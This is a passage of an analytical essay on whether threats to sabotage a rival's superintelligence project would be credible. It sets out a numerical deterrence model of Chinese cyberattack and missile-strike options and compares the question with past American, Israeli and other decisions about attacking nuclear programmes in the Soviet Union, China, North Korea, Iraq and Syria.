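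An overt cyberattack is more informative because it causes real damage, the target can usually guess who launched it, and the attacker accepts some risk of a wider conflict. A rival that had assumed the attacker feared any confrontation would have to reconsider. This is the best evidence of will that the proposal offers, and it may be enough to bring a cautious government to negotiate. Delaney thinks it somewhat more likely than not that China would go as far as sabotage if it expected American superintelligence to disempower it. But a target that has protected its projects against cyberattack, or can tolerate the delays, still has to estimate whether the same opponent would bomb a data centre. The cyberattack shows only that the opponent will accept the risks of a cyberattack, which are much smaller than those of bombing.

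## A worked example of the decision to carry out the threat

To judge whether a rival would bomb its data centre, a state has to work through the decision from the rival's side. Suppose China has threatened to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence, and the United States has gone ahead anyway. China must now either carry out its threat or wait. The roles could equally be reversed. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the decision fit together, and are not estimates of what either government believes. RAND has published a mathematical model of a related choice, in which a state deciding whether to speed up its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

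### What China loses by striking and by waiting

Let d be the chance that the United States comes to dominate China if China does nothing, and let L be China's loss if that happens. China's expected loss from doing nothing is then dL.

An attack succeeds with probability s, where success means removing the danger of domination, not just damaging some equipment. The attack leads to a major war with probability e, and China's loss from such a war would be W. If there is no war but the attack fails, China faces the same chance of domination, d, as before. China's expected loss from attacking is eW + (1 − e)(1 − s)dL, and it does better to attack when this is less than dL, its expected loss from not attacking.

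Suppose L is 100 and W is 150, so that a major war would be 1.5 times as bad as domination, and suppose d is 0.5. The loss from waiting is then 50. The table compares this with the losses at two rungs of the escalation ladder.

| China's option | s | e | Expected cost of war | Remaining cost of domination | Total | d above which it beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | – | – | 0 | 50 | 50 | – |
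| Cyberattack | 0.4 | 0.1 | 15 | 27 | 42 | 0.33 |
| Missile strike | 0.7 | 0.3 | 45 | 10.5 | 55.5 | 0.57 |

China would launch the cyberattack, because its expected loss would be 42, compared with 50 if it did nothing. It would not fire the missiles, so that threat is less credible, even though a missile strike is much more likely to stop the American project. Moving from the cyberattack to the missile strike triples the risk of war but does not quite double the chance of success. If the risk of war from a missile strike were 0.25 instead of 0.3, China's expected loss would be 48.75 and it would strike. No intelligence service can reliably tell a 25 per cent risk of war from a 30 per cent one, so both governments could study the same facts and disagree about whether China would carry out the threat.

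The last column gives the break-even values of d. China would launch the cyberattack if it put the chance of domination above about 0.33, and it would prefer the missile strike to waiting only above about 0.57. If it had both options, it would still prefer to start with the cyberattack unless d was above about 0.91.

Better American security could change that, because with d at 0.5 the cyberattack stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below about 0.22. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect major AI projects to become much harder to hack, partly because each project could use large numbers of AI systems to fix its own software. They argue that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the example, good security protects the United States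 completely as long as China's estimate of d stays below 0.57. Above that level, missiles are China's best option.

A government may launch an attack without expecting it to succeed. The cyberattack in the example is more likely to fail than to work. Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND commentary on the 2025 proposal, makes the general point in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He explains that a state deciding whether to attack compares attacking with the status quo, so a state that finds the status quo desperate may start a disastrous war, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller also notes that when an attack has very little downside, there is little reason to refrain even if it will almost certainly fail. In the formula, an attack that carries no risk of war is better than waiting whenever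 s is above zero.

### Higher stakes on both sides

If both L and W double, the cyberattack costs 84 and the missile strike 111, compared with 100 for waiting, so China makes the same choices as before. Its choices depend on the ratio of W to L. If only L doubles, the missile strike costs 66 and waiting costs 100, so China fires. If only W doubles, even the cyberattack, at 57, costs more than waiting, so China does nothing.

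Hendrycks and colleagues claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". This claim is about L and perhaps d. It does not by itself show that a state would strike, because W matters just as much.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give weight to both considerations. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. In the example, such evidence would move d past the break-even point for a missile strike.

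### Why the United States might race anyway

So far the calculation has concerned whether China would carry out its threat, but even a threat it would carry out may fail to deter. The 2025 RAND commentary, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argues that a state that halts AI development loses essentially the same thing as one that is attacked, namely its programme. The threatened state then has little reason to halt, because if it continues, the attack might not come.

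Let G be what the United States would gain from a successful project, and k what it still has to spend. Let b be the probability it assigns to a Chinese attack, s the probability that an attack would work, and x the harm an attack would do beyond stopping the project. Halting is worth 0. Racing succeeds unless China attacks and the attack works, so its expected value is (1 − bs)G − k − bx. Racing is better than halting when (1 − bs)G is greater than k + bx.

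Suppose G is 100, k is 20 and b is 0.5, and the attack is the cyberattack, with s at 0.4. Sabotage then stops the project one time in five. The expected gain is 80, so after spending 20 the United States is still 60 better off than if it had halted. To deter the United States, the attack would have to cause additional harm greater than 120, which is more than the project is worth.

The RAND argument also holds almost exactly in this example. If sabotage stops the project and does no other harm, the United States ends up at −20, compared with 0 if it had halted voluntarily, and the only difference is the money spent on the project. Once that money is spent, the two outcomes are equal, and the added harm needed to deter rises to 160. The same threat is therefore weaker against a programme that has already paid for its data centres than against one still deciding whether to build them.

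Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the cost of protecting the project, which would raise k. If that cost brought the remaining outlay to 50, an attack would need to add only 60 in harm. This partly supports their point, but the threat would still have to include harm well beyond the loss of the project.

The threat could work through denial alone, with x at zero, only if bs were greater than 1 − k/G, which is 0.8 here. Even if the United States were certain of an attack, the attack would need a more than 80% chance of success. Below that level, the threat has to rely on punishment rather than denial, as MIRI argued.

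Suppose China tries to raise x by adding attacks on American banks or power stations to its cyberattack. This also raises the risk of war. In the first calculation, the cyberattack stops being worthwhile for China once that risk passes about 0.17, so China can add only about seven percentage points before it would rather not act. It is hard to see how it could do the United States more than 120 in harm within that margin.

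The added harm, x, includes the harm from a major war. Suppose such a war would also cost the United States 150, and that an attack does no other extra damage. Then x is 15 for the cyberattack and 45 for the missile strike. If a cyberattack were certain, the United States would still gain 25 by racing. If a missile strike were certain, it would lose 35 by racing, so it would halt. On these numbers, China would carry out the cyberattack, which does not deter the United States, but not the missile strike, which would deter it if it were certain.

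Deterrence is easier if the prize is smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states overrate what they would gain from a race, because haste raises the risk of losing control of the AI and being first may not bring domination. If the United States came to value success at 50 instead of 100, a cyberattack it was certain to face would leave it 5 worse off than halting, so the credible threat would be enough to deter it. A state that wants to deter a rival by sabotage may therefore achieve more by persuading it that superintelligence is worth less than it thinks than by threatening a more severe attack.

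### When the target mistakes a real threat for a bluff

The United States has to guess China's estimate of d, and a fairly small mistake can lead to an attack that neither government wanted.

Suppose American companies have protected their systems so well that cyberattacks no longer work, which leaves China only the missile strike. Analysts in Washington assume that Chinese leaders put the chance of domination at 0.5. They calculate that China's expected loss would be 55.5 from a strike and 50 from waiting, conclude that the threat is a bluff, and advise the president to go ahead. But Chinese leaders put the chance at 0.65. Their expected loss is therefore 65 from waiting and about 58.7 from a strike, so they launch the strike.

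Each government acts rationally given what it believes, but both do worse than they would have done if Washington had known the truth. The United States would then have halted and ended up at 0. Instead it races into a certain strike, with an expected loss of 35. China accepts an expected loss of 58.7, when an American halt would have spared it the danger.

Delaney lists the mistaken belief that China is bluffing as one reason the United States might not back down. Chinese leaders could not correct this belief just by saying how worried they were, because, as in Fearon's model, less worried leaders would say the same.

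Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. They cite a saying from the study of nuclear accidents that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. In the example, the United States would hold back only if it thought a missile strike was at least about 70 per cent likely, so a government that took the threat seriously but thought a strike less likely than that would still go ahead.

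China can also be wrong about d. The commentary in AI Frontiers warns that a state with poor intelligence on its rival's laboratories may misread normal activity as a threat and sabotage it needlessly. Suppose that Chinese leaders put d at 0.5 when better intelligence would put it at 0.2. They launch the cyberattack believing that it reduces their expected loss from 50 to 42. Under the better estimate, the attack raises the expected loss from 20 to 25.8, so China harms itself by carrying out a credible threat.

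### Delaney's three probabilities

Delaney gives rough odds for the real case. He splits the prediction that sabotage will restrain an American bid for superintelligence into three premises and judges each assuming the earlier ones hold.

His first premise is that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China ceases to be a great power, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this premise a probability of about 70 per cent. He expects Chinese leaders to understand AI much better in the coming years, but thinks they may find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic.

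The second premise is that China will then sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months. Delaney gives this a probability of about 60 per cent, because the strategic case for sabotage seems strong to him but a government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin.

The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He again puts this at about 60 per cent, because he thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that Washington would badly want to avoid a major war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent.

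Delaney's 70 per cent is his own confidence that Chinese leaders will regard a lone American superintelligence as ruinous, whereas d is the leaders' estimate of how likely domination is if they do nothing. That estimate also depends on whether the American project will succeed.

His figures also imply a result that he does not state. If the United States backs down 60 per cent of the time, there is a chance of about 17 per cent that China sabotages the American programme and the United States does not back down. That is the outcome most likely to lead to war, and on these figures it is two-thirds as likely as the outcome in which sabotage works as intended.

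Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is safe only if each estimate takes account of the others. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but he points out that the third affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down, and that China can tell whether it would. China sabotages 80 per cent of the time when it expects the United States to yield and 30 per cent of the time when it does not. Its overall rate of sabotage is still 60 per cent, but the chance that all three premises hold rises from 25 to about 34 per cent, and the chance of sabotage followed by American defiance falls from 17 to about 8 per cent. If China misjudged what the United States would do, the figures would move the other way.

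The premises also affect the earlier decision whether to race. Delaney observes that if Washington thought China very likely to attack, and itself very likely to back down, its best course might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. The threat would then have succeeded without any sabotage. But the second premise, as he defines it, holds only if attacks cause a delay, so the 25 per cent figure leaves out the cases in which deterrence works best.

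### What the model leaves out

China decides only once in the example. In reality it could wait a month and look again, or begin with a cyberattack and keep the missiles in reserve. A failed cyberattack would make the missile strike more credible only if American persistence convinced Chinese leaders that d was higher than they had thought. Otherwise China would face the same comparison of 55.5 with 50. Repeated cyberattacks would also increase the total risk of war. If each one only delays the project and carries a 10 per cent chance of war, five carry a chance of about 41 per cent.

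The only American response in the model is a major war, but the United States might retaliate on a smaller scale. China would still launch the cyberattack if its expected loss from such retaliation were less than 8. Retaliation in kind might cause a smaller loss than that to a state that is behind, because its own AI projects are worth less to it. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. The model also doesn't cover an attack by the state that is ahead. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

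If Chinese leaders had made the threat in public, waiting would also carry domestic audience costs, and any above 5.5 would be enough to make them fire the missiles. Delaney worries that the American government might look weak if it gave in to sabotage, and that hawks might prevail even if a settlement served the country better. To avoid this, he suggests that the government say it is slowing down because of its own concerns about safety.

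The example treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney makes the same simplification and considers it somewhat accurate for China, but in the United States private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. A company that expects to collect much of G, while the rest of the country bears most of x, has less reason to stop than the government does. A Chinese threat might therefore persuade the White House but fail to halt the project, unless the White House can control the company.

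The most serious omission is uncertainty about d. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who have never dealt with superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would put d close to zero and make every threat in the example empty. Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation and so would give it only limited leverage over China or the United States. This also implies a low d, whereas the 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues implies a high one. Informed opinion on d therefore ranges from well below the lower break-even point to well above the higher one.

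In the model, a government that averaged all these views would act as if it were sure of the average, but real leaders may not average them. Some would act on the worst case, while others would wait for proof that might come too late. The target has to predict which they will do, and Mueller stresses that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. If the Chinese leaders' estimate started at 0.5, a rise of 0.07 would be enough to make them prefer the missile strike to waiting, and few analysts would claim to know another government's beliefs that precisely.

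## Soviet, Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes that were not attacked

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons, and archives now show much of what their leaders believed. American officials considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in the decade after 1945, on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and on North Korea's in 1994 and again in 2017. Each time they saw a grave danger coming but did not attack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Soviet and Chinese episodes as evidence that fear of a rival's rapid rise leads people to contemplate measures that once seemed unthinkable. But a threat of sabotage requires a government that will act, not just consider acting. These four cases can show why governments hold back, but not how often they do, since some governments did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran.

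### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of strategy from April 1950, warned that the Kremlin might be tempted to launch a surprise attack once it had enough bombs for such an attack to cancel out American superiority, and that two large atomic forces might then be "an incitement to war" rather than a deterrent. The review estimated that within four years a surprise attack could seriously damage vital American centres unless the country strengthened its defences beyond existing plans.

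This is the shift in power that Fearon later modelled. Like state B in his model, some Americans concluded that it was better to fight early. In 1950 Time's *Background For War* set out the case for preventive war, beginning with the point that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, had just suggested that the country consider "a war of aggression for peace". Major General Orvil Anderson of the air force had said that, given the order, he could break up "Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week".

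The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended an American ideal. Another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, argues that the impulse towards such a war was much stronger than many scholars had thought, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force the United States to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment.

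Hendrycks and colleagues write that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but Russell's own later account is narrower. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said he had wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. If Moscow kept refusing, he thought, war might be necessary. He had hoped the Russians would give way, but he accepted that anyone making such a threat must be prepared to have the bluff called. Some of his statements in the late 1940s were blunter, but by his own account he was recommending compellence, and his plan would have worked only if Stalin had believed that the Americans would go to war over a refusal.

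Stalin would have had good reason to doubt an American threat to attack the Soviet nuclear programme, because American planners did not expect a war with the Soviet Union to go well. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A year later NSC 68, a National Security Council paper, said that the United States could probably deliver "a powerful blow" and open the way to victory, but only in a long war. It also warned that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia after an atomic attack. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate against America's allies even while it had few atomic bombs or none.

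NSC 68 added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman evidently agreed, saying of preventive war, "You don't prevent anything but peace" (quoted in *Ethical Realism*, reproduced in VPM's *Book Excerpt*, 2006). Eisenhower mused privately about preventive war, but his administration formally rejected it in its statement of security policy at the end of 1954.

The United States never gave the Soviet Union an ultimatum over its bomb. The air force suspended Anderson, and the government disowned Matthews's speech. Soviet leaders could see that some senior Americans wanted a war but that their superiors did not.

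### China, 1961 to 1964

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that the president believed a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that "it would be intolerable", and that the United States should be prepared to act unless China gave up its programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the episode from declassified documents and point out that Kennedy reached this view before anyone in the government had thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change.

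In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. Besides diplomacy and propaganda, it included sabotage or invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Even General Curtis LeMay, an air force commander known for his aggressiveness, who signed the covering memo as acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might retaliate, the United States would struggle to justify the attack to the world, and China might not honour a ban it had signed under duress. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), a collection of the original documents, the chiefs saw "no guarantee" that force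 or any other method would secure Chinese cooperation.

The chiefs thought that Soviet help could decide whether China surrendered quickly or the conflict widened. China and the Soviet Union were by then quarrelling bitterly, and Kennedy hoped to exploit the split. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, without success. In July Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because those without such weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly have plotted against another communist state without damaging his standing in the movement he led.

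Bacevich recalls in *Tailors to the Emperor* that only five weeks before Harriman's instructions, Kennedy had said in a speech that the United States "will never start a war". Historians still disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action", and some doubt that he had anything definite in mind. The documents do not support Bundy's 1988 claim that the White House discussions were talk and not serious planning. At the end of July 1963 a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese sites with conventional weapons, and they finished one in December. It needed so many sorties that the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

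Covert action looked less risky than an open attack. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and proposed sending commandos against China's nuclear sites, with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to places as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting down their planes. Kennedy, who had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier, wanted better intelligence first. The two governments set up a group to study the idea, but no raid followed.

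State Department officials were starting to question whether the danger justified an attack. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the department's planning staff, led a study with colleagues from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. By October 1963 it had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change "the real relations of power among the major states". American forces could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless their territory was under serious attack. Johnson argued, in a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected political trouble, since Asian governments might drift towards Beijing, but thought the United States could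 counter it by reassuring its friends. After reading the paper, one White House aide told Bundy that there now seemed less incentive to attack.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, this time of the attack itself. He compared four methods:

- An American air raid would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan could not mount an air raid alone, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
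- Agents inside China could have attacked on the ground, but there were none to do it.
- A team of about 100 Nationalist saboteurs, dropped by air, could do great damage without destroying a whole facility.

Robert Johnson thought a successful attack on China's nuclear sites would give India and perhaps Japan less reason to build bombs. But the United States might not know of every site, and an attack would delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. Johnson recommended keeping force in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour.

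Others in the government thought Robert Johnson had underrated the danger. Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote after the Chinese test that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. In a 1963 study summarised by the Nautilus Institute, B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner concluded that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict. These objections have some force, since a weak nuclear state can deter a strong one without matching its arsenal. But they gave Washington reason to expect less freedom of action in Asia, a much smaller loss than the one Kennedy had feared.

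The United States gave China no clear warning. Kennedy spoke publicly in August 1963 of a "menacing situation" and of wanting to take steps, and that autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by any means. In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the secretary of state hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil the attack, stir up fears of war and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. A state threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme today would face the same problem, because a warning meant to deter the rival would also give it time to protect the programme.

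On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, accepted his senior advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open attacking the Chinese programme if war with China broke out for some other reason, or acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Bundy raised the idea of joint action again with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said that it had no importance against either superpower. China tested its first device on 16 October.

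The test also showed how little Washington had known. In August 1964 the CIA still did not expect a test before the end of the year. American analysts had assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant the analysts had photographed but believed unfinished. The Lanzhou plant had been producing suitable uranium since January, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left it intact.

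Burr and Richelson consider that Moscow's refusal effectively settled the question. They also stress that Lyndon Johnson was determined to avoid a war with China, and they think no one can tell how much the approaching election mattered. The title of The Diplomat's article credits Robert Johnson's study, but it is uncertain how much of his work the president read. The president's evening reading in May 1964 did include a short summary. A Chinese spy with a perfect record of Kennedy's private remarks in early 1963 would have wrongly predicted an attack. Kennedy had called the danger intolerable before his officials had worked out what an attack would involve, and by the time they had, Lyndon Johnson was president.

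### North Korea in 1994

Thirty years after it considered bombing China's nuclear programme in 1964, the United States considered bombing North Korea's. Silverstone (2007), in a history of the preventive war option in American foreign policy, covers both cases in a chapter on coercion against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs, and American officials feared that North Korea would build an arsenal, sell some of the material and push its neighbours into building bombs too.

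William Perry, the US secretary of defence, and Ashton Carter, one of his assistant secretaries, later wrote that the Pentagon had prepared a detailed plan to hit North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site with precision-guided bombs. They were highly confident that the attack would destroy the site without spreading radioactivity, but they worried about how North Korea would respond. Seoul lies within range of artillery just across the border, and a North Korean negotiator had already warned that it could become a "sea of fire". According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, military commanders told President Clinton that a new Korean war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, not counting civilians.

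Washington publicly threatened sanctions, not an air strike, although Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, called in the press for bombing if North Korea did not accept inspections. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June, Clinton and his advisers were discussing whether to send thousands more troops to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, was willing to freeze the programme. In the Agreed Framework that October, North Korea promised to stop producing plutonium, under inspection, in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze held for about eight years but collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

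American pressure may have helped produce the deal. Both sides knew that reinforcements would make war more likely, so the crisis somewhat resembled Schelling's rocking boat. But Clinton never had to decide whether to bomb, because Kim offered a way out first. The case is therefore good evidence that leaders took the damage retaliation could do very seriously, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done if Kim had refused.

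### North Korea in 2017

By 2017 North Korea had nuclear weapons and was close to having a missile that could carry one to the American mainland. In January, before taking office, Donald Trump responded "It won't happen!" to North Korea's claim that it would soon test such a missile. North Korea tested one on 4 July. In August H. R. McMaster, his national security adviser, said that the administration was preparing options that included preventive war. A few days later Trump warned that further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". Within hours North Korea announced that it was considering a missile strike around Guam, an American territory with large military bases. In September it tested its most powerful bomb yet, and in November it launched a missile with enough range to reach most of the United States.

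The United States did not attack North Korea's nuclear programme. The US Congressional Research Service reported in October 2017 that a war could kill between 30,000 and 300,000 people in its first days even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. North Korea's nuclear weapons raised the likely death toll, and the United States could not be sure of finding them all. President Trump's chief strategist, Steve Bannon, had told a journalist in August that there was no military solution because of what would happen to Seoul. His remark was published, so North Korea could use it to judge whether Trump was willing to attack.

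Trump's threats were also hard to obey because their conditions varied. In January he drew the line at a missile test, and in August at North Korean threats. In a September speech to the United Nations, he threatened to totally destroy North Korea if the United States had to defend itself or its allies. A government can keep its credibility when the first two lines are crossed if everyone understands that only the third is serious, but then the first two deter nothing. Trump met Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, in Singapore in June 2018, and North Korea stopped its long-range missile tests for several years without giving up its weapons. The threats may have contributed to that pause, as may tighter sanctions. Kim had also already declared his nuclear force complete, so he gave up less by stopping.

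### Which reasons would apply to a nuclear-armed AI rival

The risk of retaliation would be a stronger reason for restraint against an AI rival than it was in most of these cases. The Soviet Union before 1949, China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994 could not have destroyed an American city with a nuclear weapon. They could hurt places Washington cared about, and in the Korean case that was probably enough to deter an attack. China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes from the historical record that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. Of the four crises, the 2017 one with North Korea is the most similar to a confrontation with an AI rival, and its threats were the loudest and among the least effective.

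An attacker has reason to strike a nuclear programme before the first bomb is ready, because the bomb would give its owner a new means of retaliation. If the rival already has nuclear weapons, an attack on its AI programme would be roughly as dangerous this year as next, which removes one reason to hurry. That reason would return in a different form if the AI programme threatened the attacker's own nuclear forces, as Hendrycks and colleagues think it might. NSC 68 warned of something similar, a Soviet surprise attack that would cancel out the American arsenal, and the fear of such an attack did not lead to war. But the United States could respond by building more bombs, and it is less clear what a government could build in a few months against a superintelligence.

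Doubts about whether an attack would work were important in the Soviet and Chinese cases. They hardly mattered in the case of Yongbyon, yet Clinton still held back from bombing it, so better weapons alone would not make a threat of sabotage believable. American analysts had photographs of both Baotou and Lanzhou but misjudged what was going on inside them. A foreign government could easily make the same mistake about a data centre, even though a large one is easier to find than a hidden bomb. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too short to justify the risks of attacking. Sabotage might delay an AI programme by only months, although months could matter more in a fast race.

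The argument that persuaded many officials in 1963, that a Chinese bomb would change little, applies least well to AI. It rested on an American superiority that a small Chinese arsenal could not overcome, whereas superintelligence, as the 2025 proposal describes it, would overturn any such advantage. If that description is right, Robert Johnson's reasoning does not apply. Similar advice might still discourage an attack. A leader alarmed by a rival's AI would ask officials what would change, and with expert opinion so divided, some would answer that not much would. In the worked example, their advice would lower the leader's estimate of d or L, and a small reduction could be enough to rule out a missile strike. Officials were correct to expect caution from China, but this does not show that sceptics about superintelligence are right.

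The moral objection to preventive war may not restrain every government or apply equally to every kind of attack on an AI programme. Silverstone describes a belief, shared by American politicians and citizens for several decades after 1945, that counted against preventive war, and he ends his history with the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Bacevich contrasts the assurances of Kennedy and Reagan with the doctrine of preventive war that George W. Bush's administration adopted. An American president might therefore feel less bound by the norm today than Truman did, and the American record is little guide to how Chinese leaders would see the matter. The objection is weak on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, since corrupting a training run kills nobody, but it would apply fully to a missile attack on a data centre.

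The risk to allies would restrain the United States more than China, which has fewer allies to endanger. If the United States attacked Chinese AI projects, China could retaliate against Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, much as Robert Johnson thought in 1964 that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. No third power could play the role that Kennedy wanted for the Soviet Union, since the two leading AI states would be the attacker and the target.

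Washington also had an alternative to attacking each time. If it failed to prevent a bomb, it could still deter the bomb's use, and Lyndon Johnson reassured Asian allies of this within hours of the Chinese test. In 1994 it could accept a North Korean freeze that inspectors could check at one known site. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent, and that could not verify a halt, would have neither option, so it would have a stronger reason to attack than American leaders had in any of these crises.

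## Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes that were attacked

American presidents considered bombing Soviet, Chinese and North Korean nuclear sites but held back each time. Israel, however, destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026. These cases support the view that states will carry out threats against a rival's dangerous technology. They also show how the threatened governments behaved, which matters as much, because a threat that has to be carried out has already failed to change the rival's behaviour.

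### Israel's raid on Osirak

Iraq agreed to buy the reactor that became known as Osirak from France in 1975. It was meant for research, but Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel began with covert methods. Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that Israel filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab scientists, and that its agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French factory in April 1979. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Israel also tried diplomatic pressure, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid.

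On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and no Israelis died. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost.

Israel had a strong motive, and the raid was likely to succeed because Iraq's programme depended on one reactor. Retaliation was also unlikely because Iraq was already fighting Iran. Iranian aircraft had bombed Osirak the previous September but done little damage. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Libya wanted to hit back at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was much interested in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but none landed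 near it.

Fuhrmann calls the raid on Osirak a "bolt from the blue". An ultimatum would have given Iraq time to improve its air defences, the same objection that Robert Johnson raised to warning China in 1964. The raid is therefore good evidence that a government will attack, but not of whether Iraq would have yielded to an explicit threat.

The Syrian case shows that the credibility of a threat depends heavily on who makes it. In 2007 Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would bring "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September, and few leaders objected. Israel was the weaker of the two allies, but it attacked because it had more to fear from a Syrian bomb.

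### Whether the raid slowed Iraq down

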